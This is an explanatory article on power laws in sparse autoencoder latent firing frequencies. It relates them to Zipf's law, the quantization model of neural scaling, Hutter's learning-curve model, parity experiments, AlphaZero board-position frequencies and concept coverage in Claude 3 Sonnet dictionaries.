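# Power laws in sparse autoencoder feature frequencies and the quanta hypothesis

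## Sparse autoencoders, firing frequencies and power laws

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. The SAE approximates this vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

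Researchers use a dictionary because single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 dimensions, so it can fit only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as few features are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone.

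### What the autoencoder computes

Write x for an activation vector with d numbers and N for the dictionary size, which is much larger than d. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and sets every negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The vector h has N entries, one for each latent, and most of them are zero. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for every latent. It scales each direction by the matching entry of h and adds them up:

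x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make a two-part loss small, on average over many tokens:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ ||h||₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising the weight λ makes fewer latents fire but makes the copy less accurate.

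The L1 penalty in this ReLU design has the side effect of shrinking every entry, because it penalises an entry's size as well as its presence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied the TopK design to language models. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes everything below it, and directly penalises the number of active latents (the L0).

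A latent is one entry of the SAE's dictionary, with its direction and its firing pattern. For example, one latent that OpenAI found in GPT-4 fires on sentences about human flaws, such as a remark that somebody's father was not perfect. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents, whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, distinguish the two mathematically. In their model, each feature occurs in the activations with its own probability, and the SAE allocates some number of latents to it, which may be none, one or thousands. Whether latents match features one to one is disputed, and a good part of the argument about frequencies depends on the answer.

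### Firing frequency

The firing frequency p_i of latent i is the share of tokens on which its entry in h is above zero. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) equivalently writes it as the mean of an on/off indicator. Researchers can measure it by running text through the language model and the SAE and counting the tokens on which the latent is active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about ten million tokens, and left out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

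Firing counts span many orders of magnitude. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, about 80, fired on more than a tenth of all tokens. Other latents are dead, which Gao and colleagues define as not having fired in ten million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and used the countermeasures. The low end of a frequency curve therefore depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Sampling noise also affects this end most. A latent that fires once in five million tokens will fire about twice in a sample of ten million, but may well fire once or four times.

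One identity ties all the frequencies together. For a single token, the number of active latents is a sum of N indicators, each equal to 1 if its latent fires and 0 otherwise. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the latents fire independently, so

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N = mean number of latents active per token = mean L0.

In a TopK SAE, k latents fire on each token. In a JumpReLU SAE, the number varies from token to token around an average that training can target; the Gemma Scope SAE that *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses has a target of 50. In a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32, the mean firing frequency must be 32/32,768, or just under 0.1%, regardless of the text or the language model. Doubling the number of latents at the same k halves the mean. The experimenter thus sets the sum of the latents' firing frequencies.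 No such constraint applies to the language model's features, which is one reason for caution about inferring their frequencies from those of the latents.

### Power laws and Zipf's law

Sort the latents from most to least frequent and let i be the rank. The frequencies follow a power law if

p_i = C i^(−s)

for some constant C and some rank exponent s. Taking logarithms gives log p_i = log C − s log i, so on a plot with both axes logarithmic the curve is a straight line with slope −s. Doubling the rank always multiplies the frequency by the same factor, 2^(−s), at the top of the list as at the bottom. An exponential fall has no such property, since there each further step down the ranking costs the same factor and the tail vanishes much sooner.

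Zipf's law is the case of s near 1, and word frequencies are its standard example. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times. With s exactly 1, the law predicts 34,986 occurrences for the second most common word and 23,324 for the third. The actual counts are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and", so the prediction is close for "of" and about a fifth too low for "and".

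Over a whole vocabulary a slightly different formula does better. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot added an offset b to the rank:

p_i proportional to 1/(i + b)^s

The offset flattens the top of the curve and leaves the rest nearly alone. On logarithmic axes the local slope is s · i/(i + b), which approaches s once i is much larger than b. For words, Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, gives s of about 1 and b of about 2.7. With those values the slope is only 0.27 at the first rank and already 0.97 at the hundredth. (For the three words above the offset actually does worse than the plain law. It earns its place on the curve as a whole.)

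SAE firing frequencies can need an offset for a reason that doesn't apply to word frequencies. Only one word can occupy a position in a text, so word frequencies sum to 1, whereas firing frequencies sum to the mean L0. For the SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32, the plain law with s = 1 requires C to be 32 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32,768, which is about 10.97. The most frequent latent would then have to fire on about 290% of tokens. Mandelbrot's offset of 2.7 lowers this to 94%, which is extreme but possible. A shallower slope would also avoid the problem. With s = 0.7 and no offset, the top latent would fire on about 44% of tokens. So for some combinations of slope, dictionary size and sparsity, the curve has to bend at the top because no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens, and the bend is not evidence about the language model.

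An analogy with language gives one reason to expect a power law among latents. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) compares features, the units of meaning in a model's computation, to words, the units of meaning in sentences, and suggests that a similar mechanism might shape both distributions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses a Zipfian distribution by default, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow power laws. This choice affects training, because very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error.

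Research on word frequencies also gives reason for some caution. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to 31,075 English texts, and even the best version passed a standard goodness-of-fit test in only about 40% of cases. Piantadosi points out that the usual plot of frequency against rank can mislead. Even if all words were equally probable, some would occur more often than others in any sample, and sorting them by count would produce a falling curve by chance. He avoids this by splitting the sample and taking the ranks from one half and the frequencies from the other. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to words, so it also applies to latents, especially rare ones. He adds that many different processes can generate Zipf's law, so a theory gains little support from deriving it. Similarly,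 a straight line on a plot of firing frequencies would not show which process produced it.

### Two exponents, one letter

Much of the theory concerns the rare end of the distribution, and for that a second exponent is more convenient. Add up the frequencies of everything beyond rank n. If s is greater than 1, an integral approximates the sum well:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ C n^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

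The total frequency of the latents beyond rank n is itself a power law in n, with tail exponent alpha = s − 1. For s = 1.5, alpha is 0.5, so n must quadruple to halve the total. This law does not hold for s ≤ 1, because the infinite sum diverges and the tail's total in a finite dictionary depends on the dictionary's size. With s = 1 and 32,768 latents, the 1,024 most frequent latents, about 3% of the dictionary, account for 68% of all firings.

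Below, s is the rank exponent and alpha is s − 1. The literature has no standard notation. Michaud and colleagues write the law as i^(−(1+α)), so their alpha is the tail exponent. *SynthSAEBench* writes it as i^(−α) and Ayonrinde's paper as 1/(i + β)^α, so alpha in those papers is s here, as it is in the papers on word frequencies. An alpha of 0.5 therefore means a slope of 1.5 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second, and the tail sum converges only under the first. Shu and colleagues instead use alpha for the weight of the sparsity penalty, and Gao and colleagues use it for a constant in a fitted curve.

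The mix-up can happen inside a single paper. Michaud and colleagues measured rank slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 in two SAEs and wrote that, if latents matched features one to one, alpha would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Alpha would be −0.43 and −0.26 by their own definition.

A third exponent appears when researchers plot a histogram of how many items have each frequency, instead of ranking the items by frequency. According to Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues, a ranking with exponent s corresponds, for large counts, to a histogram that falls with exponent 1 + 1/s. Zipf's law, with s = 1, therefore has an exponent of 2 in the histogram.

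### Two kinds of scaling law

A neural scaling law states that a model's loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of training steps. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Each tenfold increase in one of these quantities cuts the loss by the same factor, often after subtracting the irreducible loss, a constant that no amount of scale removes. One explanation for the power law, the quantization model, is that networks learn separate skills in order of how often each is useful.

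In dictionary scaling laws, the language model stays fixed, and the SAE's reconstruction error falls as a power of its dictionary size or its training compute. Gao and colleagues measure this in two ways, by finding the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, or by training an SAE of each size until it stops improving. They regard the first method as "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, since a larger dictionary has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. They also note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation with a single latent, by placing latents densely over the whole space, and we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations. A falling error is therefore consistent with the SAE discovering new features, but does not establish that it has.

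It is still unclear whether firing frequencies follow a power law, and whether such a law connects the scaling of networks to the scaling of dictionaries. On one view it does, because networks and dictionaries both learn the most frequent items first, and the remaining error is the combined weight of the rarer items they have not learned. A rival view attributes scaling to geometry. Some features are feature manifolds, whose values lie on a curve or surface, and more capacity lets the same few shapes be approximated more finely. A third view is that SAE training itself shapes the frequencies by splitting and merging features, so the frequency curve describes the dictionary more than the network under study.

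## The quantization model: skills learned in order of frequency

The quantization model is the main theory behind the view that frequency drives scaling. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to explain how the average loss of large networks can fall smoothly with scale even though some abilities appear abruptly. Both can happen if a network learns many small skills one at a time, because the average over many small jumps looks like a smooth curve. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the other use of "quantization" in engineering, which means rounding a network's numbers to lower precision.

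"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" starts from the conjecture that prediction problems such as language modelling break down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. One quantum might be a fact, another a method for adding numbers. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.

Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, and the authors conjecture that a well-trained network learns them in that order. A larger network therefore gets further down the same list. Finally, they conjecture that use frequencies follow a power law. If p_k is the share of tokens on which the k-th quantum improves the prediction, then

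p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), with α > 0.

This is a rank exponent s = 1 + α, so their alpha is the tail exponent defined earlier.

The order in which a network learns quanta depends on their usefulness, while the power law describes how often they apply. The two rankings match only if every quantum improves the prediction by the same amount whenever it applies. Otherwise, the network could learn a rare skill that greatly reduces the loss when it applies before a common one that reduces it only slightly.

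### From use frequencies to loss

The simplest derivation assumes that each token depends on exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. The use frequencies then sum to 1, as word frequencies do, and this fixes the constant in the power law:

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

Here ζ(1+α) is the infinite sum 1 + 2^(−(1+α)) + 3^(−(1+α)) + …, which is about 3.54 for α = 0.34. The most common quantum would then matter on 28% of tokens, and the thousandth on about one token in 37,000.

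Let a be the average loss on tokens whose quantum the network has learned, and b the higher loss on the others. A network with the first n quanta has an expected loss of

L_n = a (p_1 + … + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because the frequencies sum to 1, this simplifies to

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The constant a is the irreducible loss. Everything above it, the excess loss, is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta that the network lacks. With the earlier formula for the tail sum, this becomes

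L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

The excess loss therefore falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of quanta the network has learned. With α = 0.34, a network with 1,000 quanta lacks the quantum it needs on about 7.9% of tokens, and a network with 10,000 lacks it on about 3.6%.

The result doesn't depend much on every quantum having the same a and b. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" works out two alternatives. In the first, a network without quantum k has a loss of −log p_k on the relevant tokens, and learning the quantum reduces this to zero. The excess loss then includes an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n, which bends the curve slightly. In the second, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right answer by a fixed factor, and the excess loss again follows a plain power law.

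### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can directly count the quanta in a language model, so the model has to connect n to something measurable. Write M for the number of parameters, since N already stands for dictionary size. If every quantum takes up c parameters, a network has room for n ≈ M/c of them, and

L − a ∝ M^(−α)

The parameter exponent is therefore α. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes a version of this derivation in which the number of parameters each quantum needs is random, with mean c. The exponent stays the same, and the excess loss is multiplied by c^α, so with α = 0.34, doubling c raises the excess loss by about 27%. This holds only if the number of parameters a quantum needs is unrelated to its rank k. If it grew as k^γ, the total for n quanta would grow as n^(1+γ) and the exponent would drop to α/(1+γ).

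For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A training set of D samples contains about D p_k examples of quantum k. The last quantum learned is the one for which D p_n = τ, and since p_n falls as n^(−(1+α)),

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), so L − a ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

The data exponent, α_D, is smaller than the parameter exponent, α, because each quantum is rarer than the last, so collecting τ examples of it takes more data. With α = 0.34, ten times the parameters gives ten times as many quanta and leaves 10^(−0.34), or about 46%, of the excess loss. Ten times the data gives only about 5.6 times as many quanta. The data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, so about 56% of the excess loss remains. Halving the excess loss takes 7.7 times the parameters or 15.4 times the data. The factor for data is twice the factor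 for parameters for any α, because 1/α_D = 1 + 1/α.

This difference is easy to see at alpha = 0.34 but not at small values. At alpha = 0.083, the parameter exponent measured on a family of language models, a tenfold increase in parameters would leave 83% of the excess loss, and a tenfold increase in data would leave 84%.

Loss scales with training steps in the same way under the further assumption that the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The number of quanta learned in S steps is then proportional to S^(1/(1+α)), and the scaling exponent is again α/(1+α).

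These formulas treat parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, each limiting learning when the other is plentiful. The authors acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint law in which parameters and unique data together limit the number of learned quanta. This law counts only unique data, on the grounds that repeated passes over the same text do not supply new rare skills.

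### Hutter's earlier model

The data exponent α/(1+α) is older than the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived it from what he presented as the simplest model that could produce such learning curves. Every example consists of a single feature, such as a word, which has a fixed label. The learner memorises each labelled feature it encounters and makes an error on any feature it has not encountered before. After D examples, the chance of an error on the next one is

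E_D = sum over i of p_i (1 − p_i)^D

Each term is the chance that feature i comes up next, multiplied by the chance that it was absent from all D earlier examples. Features much more frequent than 1/D have almost certainly occurred already, so they contribute almost nothing, while features much rarer than 1/D contribute nearly their whole frequency. The error is therefore roughly the total frequency of the features rarer than 1/D. If frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), this total scales as D^(−α/(1+α)), by the same calculation as above with τ = 1. In Hutter's simulations, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1.

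Hutter also tried other distributions. If a finite number of features are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than the curves observed in deep learning, whose exponents are below 0.5. Within this model, a slow power law in the loss is therefore a reason to suspect a heavy tail in the frequencies. Ordinary word frequencies, with alpha near 0, show what happens when the tail is too heavy. On the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the fit worsened as the learner worked through the finite supply of words.

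The later model differs mainly in its threshold. With τ = 1, whether a network has learned a rare item depends on a single chance draw, and Hutter found that the error at any one step varied so much between runs that he had to average over many runs, or over time, to get a smooth curve. If a quantum needs 100 examples, the number seen typically varies by only about 10%, and Michaud and colleagues cite this lower variance as one advantage of a large τ. They also added the parameter law and tested the idea on real networks, whereas Hutter did not treat model size or compute. He described his model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" and left open whether the relation between the two exponents holds outside it.

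### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with known quanta to test whether networks can behave as the quantization model requires. In a sparse parity problem, the input is a string of random bits, and the answer is 0 if a few particular bits contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. The network isn't told which bits matter. Parity is convenient because partial knowledge is useless. If three bits matter, knowing only two of them is no better than guessing.

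Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems. The experiments used 500 subtasks, each with its own random set of three bits from the same 100. Another 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, indicate the subtask. If control bit 2 is on, the network must compute the parity of subtask 2's three bits. Subtask i appears with probability proportional to i^(−1.4), so alpha = 0.4. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained on either up to five million distinct samples or a continuous stream of fresh ones.

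On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the average loss fell smoothly as an approximate power law in parameters, samples and steps. Results for network size were noisier. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" suggests this may be because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

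The exponents matched the theory only roughly:

- For parameters, the exponent was below alpha when alpha was small and above it when alpha was large.
- For training steps, the exponent was consistently too high. At alpha = 0.4 the theory gives 0.29, and the measured value was about 0.45.
- For samples, the exponent was well above the prediction at small alpha.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" attributes the higher-than-predicted exponent for training steps to the time each subtask took to learn, which grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. But using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, so something else must contribute. The finite number of subtasks may also contribute, because cutting off the tail of rare subtasks steepens the loss curve. With α = 0.4, subtasks 101 to 500 have a little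 under half the total frequency that an endless tail beyond rank 100 would have. For samples, the paper attributes the discrepancy to early stopping, which ended training when the test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned every subtask they eventually could. Including the subtasks learned afterwards, the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a smooth scaling law from separate skills learned at different times. It provides no direct evidence about language, because its data consist by design of discrete, independent subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law.

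*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar result for 64 independent two-bit parity problems. The network tended to learn more frequent problems earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. The paper then considers skills that build on one another, which the original model leaves out. In its theory, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the quantum's use frequency and κ measures how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. Frequency alone determines the order only if κ is the same for all quanta.

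They tested this with pairs of tasks in which the answer to the "child" task depends on the answer to its "parent". When child tasks occurred 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, networks learned the parents first. When child tasks occurred five times as often, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the parent. The same target functions can therefore produce different quanta depending on how often each occurs in the data, which complicates the idea of a single fixed list of quanta.

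### Clustering tokens by gradient

There is no list of subtasks for language, so Michaud and colleagues tried to discover quanta in Pythia-70m, the smallest of the Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has about 19 million parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.

Their method uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token lists how the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's parameters. If the network uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions. The procedure was as follows:

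1. Choose 10,000 tokens from the test portion of The Pile, a large text collection, on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats. This means the model gave the correct token a probability of more than 90%.
2. Leave out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, since such tokens are very common and clustered badly in early trials.
3. Compute the gradient for each token, using only the attention and MLP layers, and scale it to length 1.
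4. Convert the angle between every pair of gradients to a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. Group the tokens by spectral clustering, a standard method that divides a set of items using their pairwise similarities.

Many of the resulting clusters had a recognisable theme. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but some were more abstract. In one of these, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, so the tokens were different numbers. For a second language model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a".

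If clusters correspond to quanta, and the parameter exponent of 0.083 equals alpha, the theory also predicts that cluster sizes, sorted from largest to smallest, should fall as a power law in rank with an exponent of 1.083. Spectral clustering leaves the number of clusters as a free choice, so the paper plots curves for many choices and measures the slope of the line that bounds them all. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured exponent is about 1.24. The paper considers this within the margin of error because it estimates the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

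This is weak support, because the scaling exponent alpha equals s − 1. A slope of 1.24 gives alpha = 0.24, almost three times the value from the loss curve. Increasing parameters tenfold would then leave 58% of the excess loss instead of 83%. If the slope is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, alpha could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, and the same increase would leave between 91% and 36% of the excess loss.

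The same method was also inaccurate on multitask sparse parity, where it gave a rank exponent of about 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. A separate simulation, which replaced gradients with random vectors grouped around 1,000 centres, also produced errors of about 0.2, and its curves sagged in the middle like the ones from the language model. The paper notes that some of the language-model curves do not look like clean power laws.

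The tokens are also a selective sample. The power law in the theory describes how often each quantum is useful across all text, including quanta that the network has not yet learned. The sample includes only tokens that a very small model already predicts almost perfectly, and it leaves out those the model could predict by copying. It is also small, with 10,000 tokens divided into 1,000 clusters, or ten per cluster on average. The smallest clusters have fewer, so the counting noise that Piantadosi described for rare words affects the range used to measure the slope.

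Clustering also assigns each token to a single group, as if it depended on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", since the loss on most language tokens improves at several model sizes. They consider such tokens polygenic, meaning that several quanta affect the prediction. They also describe the clustering method as neither very principled nor scalable. In a short talk that shares the paper's title, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) said that not all the clusters are meaningful and that it is "kind of complicated" whether the account describes language modelling. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the clusters and adds that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent, although many build on others.

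### Board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, applied the model outside language. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions and a tree search to choose moves. Its playing strength, the quantity from which Elo ratings are calculated, rises as a power of the network's size. Nobody knows what AlphaZero's quanta are, so Neumann and Gros used board positions as stand-ins, whose frequencies they could count exactly.

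Position frequencies followed power laws in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, although the curves for Oware and Checkers had a bump. The rank exponents s, which Neumann and Gros call alpha, lay between about 0.75 and 1.05. So s − 1 is negative or barely above zero, but the quantization model produces a scaling law only if it is positive. The comparison isn't exact, because the model concerns loss and the measured scaling law concerns playing strength, but the position frequencies in training cannot simply be substituted for p_k in the derivation.

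Random play produces almost the same power law, so the law must come from the game tree. Suppose every position leads to B others with equal probability. After d moves there are B^d positions, each reached in a fraction B^(−d) of games. A position's frequency is then inversely proportional to the number of positions at its depth, and s is about 1.

Minniti and colleagues suggest that the frequencies of quanta in language have a similar origin, in a tree with a few general skills at the root and a growing number of specialised ones further out. An even split of uses among the branches would again give s = 1 and alpha = 0. For alpha to be positive, total use must shrink from one level to the next. If each level has ten times as many skills as the one above it, alpha = 0.34 requires each level's total use to be about 46% of that of the level above. Minniti and colleagues assume such a relation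 but do not measure it in language.

Board games make it possible to test whether changing the frequency distribution also changes the scaling law, which is hard to do with natural text. Neumann and Gros did this for Connect Four by varying the temperature, which controls how randomly moves are chosen. At low temperatures, the tail of the frequency curve became steeper, and playing strength grew faster with network size. The probability of choosing an optimal move stayed constant over this range, so they attribute the change to the distribution of positions rather than to better or worse play. The two exponents rose together, but not in the straight line that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest temperatures, a small group of positions made up 75 to 90% of all visits, so it is unclear how much the tail mattered there.

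Neumann and Gros also found that the network's error was lowest on the most frequent positions and increased with frequency rank. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects the error, because difficulty would have produced the opposite order. The frequent positions in Connect Four are openings, which are the hardest to evaluate, and a conventional solver needed exponentially less time as rank increased. However, the error increased gradually, without the step from learned to unlearned that the quantization model predicts. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because positions are not independent quanta, since what a network learns about one helps with others.

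Oware and Checkers also departed from the model in that, beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so a small set of simple endings recurs very often. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these endings better than smaller ones but evaluated openings worse, and the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. In the quantization model, a larger network keeps every common skill a smaller one has. Neumann and Gros suspect self-play is the cause, because the correct value of an opening changes as the players improve while the value of an ending hardly changes. The targets don't shift in this way when a language model is trained on a fixed collection of text, so the forgetting may be specific to games.

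## The case for treating dictionary features as quanta

The quantization model applies to SAEs almost unchanged. A dictionary with more latents can represent more features, just as a larger network can learn more quanta. If the dictionary represents the most frequent features first, its reconstruction error should fall as a power law in dictionary size. Michaud and colleagues describe this version in their 2025 paper on SAE scaling, before introducing a more general model that includes feature manifolds.

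### One latent for each feature

In the discrete-feature model, each feature has a single direction in activation space. Feature i is present at strength 1 on a share p_i of tokens and absent on the rest. If the SAE has no latent for the feature, its reconstruction omits a unit vector each time the feature occurs, which adds 1 to the squared error. One latent pointing in the right direction removes this error but adds a sparsity penalty of λ each time it is active. A second latent for the same feature removes no further error.

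Giving a latent to feature i therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ). The factor 1 − λ is the same for every feature, so only frequency matters, and the best dictionary of size N has one latent for each of the N most frequent features. Write P for the sum of all the feature frequencies, which is also the mean number of features present on a token. The average loss is then

L(N) = λP + (1 − λ)(p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + …)

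If feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) with α above zero, the sum in brackets falls as N^(−α), and the loss approaches λP at the same rate. The constant λP comes entirely from the sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error is the sum in brackets, so in this model it approaches zero as the dictionary grows.

The simplest derivation for networks required every token to depend on a single quantum. This one allows many features per token by assuming that their directions are at right angles, so the squared errors from missing features add up. The assumption can't hold exactly in a real network, because superposition gives it more features than dimensions. When two missing features occur together, their squared error is 2 + 2 cos θ instead of 2, where θ is the angle between them. For random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 and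 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the extra terms mostly cancel. They would not cancel for related features that point in similar directions and tend to occur in the same texts.

The model also assumes that a latent fires only when its own feature is present. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions but make them "for the sake of expedience".

Assuming equal gains is another simplification, and this one affects the exponent. Missing a feature of strength a adds a² to the squared error, so an SAE should rank features by p_i a_i² (ignoring the penalty). As with quanta, it might learn a rare, strong feature before a common, weak one. If squared strength changes with rank as i^(−δ), the error falls as N^(−(α+δ)), so its exponent depends on both frequency and strength.

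Finally, the model assumes the power law in the frequencies. Michaud and colleagues introduce it because it reproduces the scaling SAEs are already known to show, so a falling error can't confirm the model by itself. The model's more specific prediction is about which features a dictionary of a given size contains.

### Which concepts get their own latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence for this prediction in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, leaving roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

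To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, researchers gave Sonnet a prompt ending in that concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

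Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had their own latents, while rare or absent elements did not. Templeton and colleagues then compared four families of concepts: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each family, choosing ones that vary widely in frequency and have a single-word name with few other meanings. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have its own latent was similar in all four families.

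In each of the three SAEs, the threshold frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This is a little under one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and a little under one per 12 million for the largest. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlap.

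This fits the main prediction of the discrete-feature model well. Nothing in the training objective refers to elements or cities, yet the dictionaries included such concepts in rough order of frequency, and adding latents extended the list to rarer ones. The larger dictionaries also had some groups of latents with no counterpart in the smallest one. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group for earthquakes near the latents for San Francisco.

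The match is weaker for the power law. In the model, the threshold for a dictionary of size N is p_N, the frequency of the last feature it includes, so a threshold proportional to 1/N means s = 1. The number of live latents rose about 11-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, so the threshold should fall about 11-fold if s = 1 and about 39-fold if s = 1.5. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law. But at s = 1, alpha is zero, and the model no longer gives an error that falls as N^(−α). An approximate overlap of three curves can't rule out a value of s somewhat above 1, so the result supports the order of inclusion better than it supports any particular exponent.

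The transition was also gradual. The measured probability rose along a roughly S-shaped (sigmoid) curve in the logarithm of frequency, whereas the discrete-feature model implies a step, with a latent for every feature above the threshold and for none below it. Differences in strength between features could blur the step. So could errors in the frequencies, which came from counting each name where it appeared between spaces in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count for "lead" includes many uses unrelated to the metal. Counting names also misses cases where a latent fires on a description or on the same concept in another language, both common in these dictionaries.

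The count of live latents is also uncertain, especially for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues looked for dead latents in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent that fires at random on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of that length. Some of the "dead" latents in the largest SAE may therefore have been rare ones, and the close match for that SAE depends partly on the length of the sample.

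More basically, it is unclear whether the result describes what the SAEs learned or what Sonnet learned. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. Sonnet may represent rarely mentioned elements well, but the SAEs may have had too few latents to include them. Or Sonnet may represent them weakly, in which case the dictionaries partly reflect the order in which Sonnet itself learned. Only the second explanation would connect dictionary features to the network's quanta, and Templeton and colleagues say they can't separate the two.

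In one example, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The dictionary clearly didn't capture everything the network had learned.

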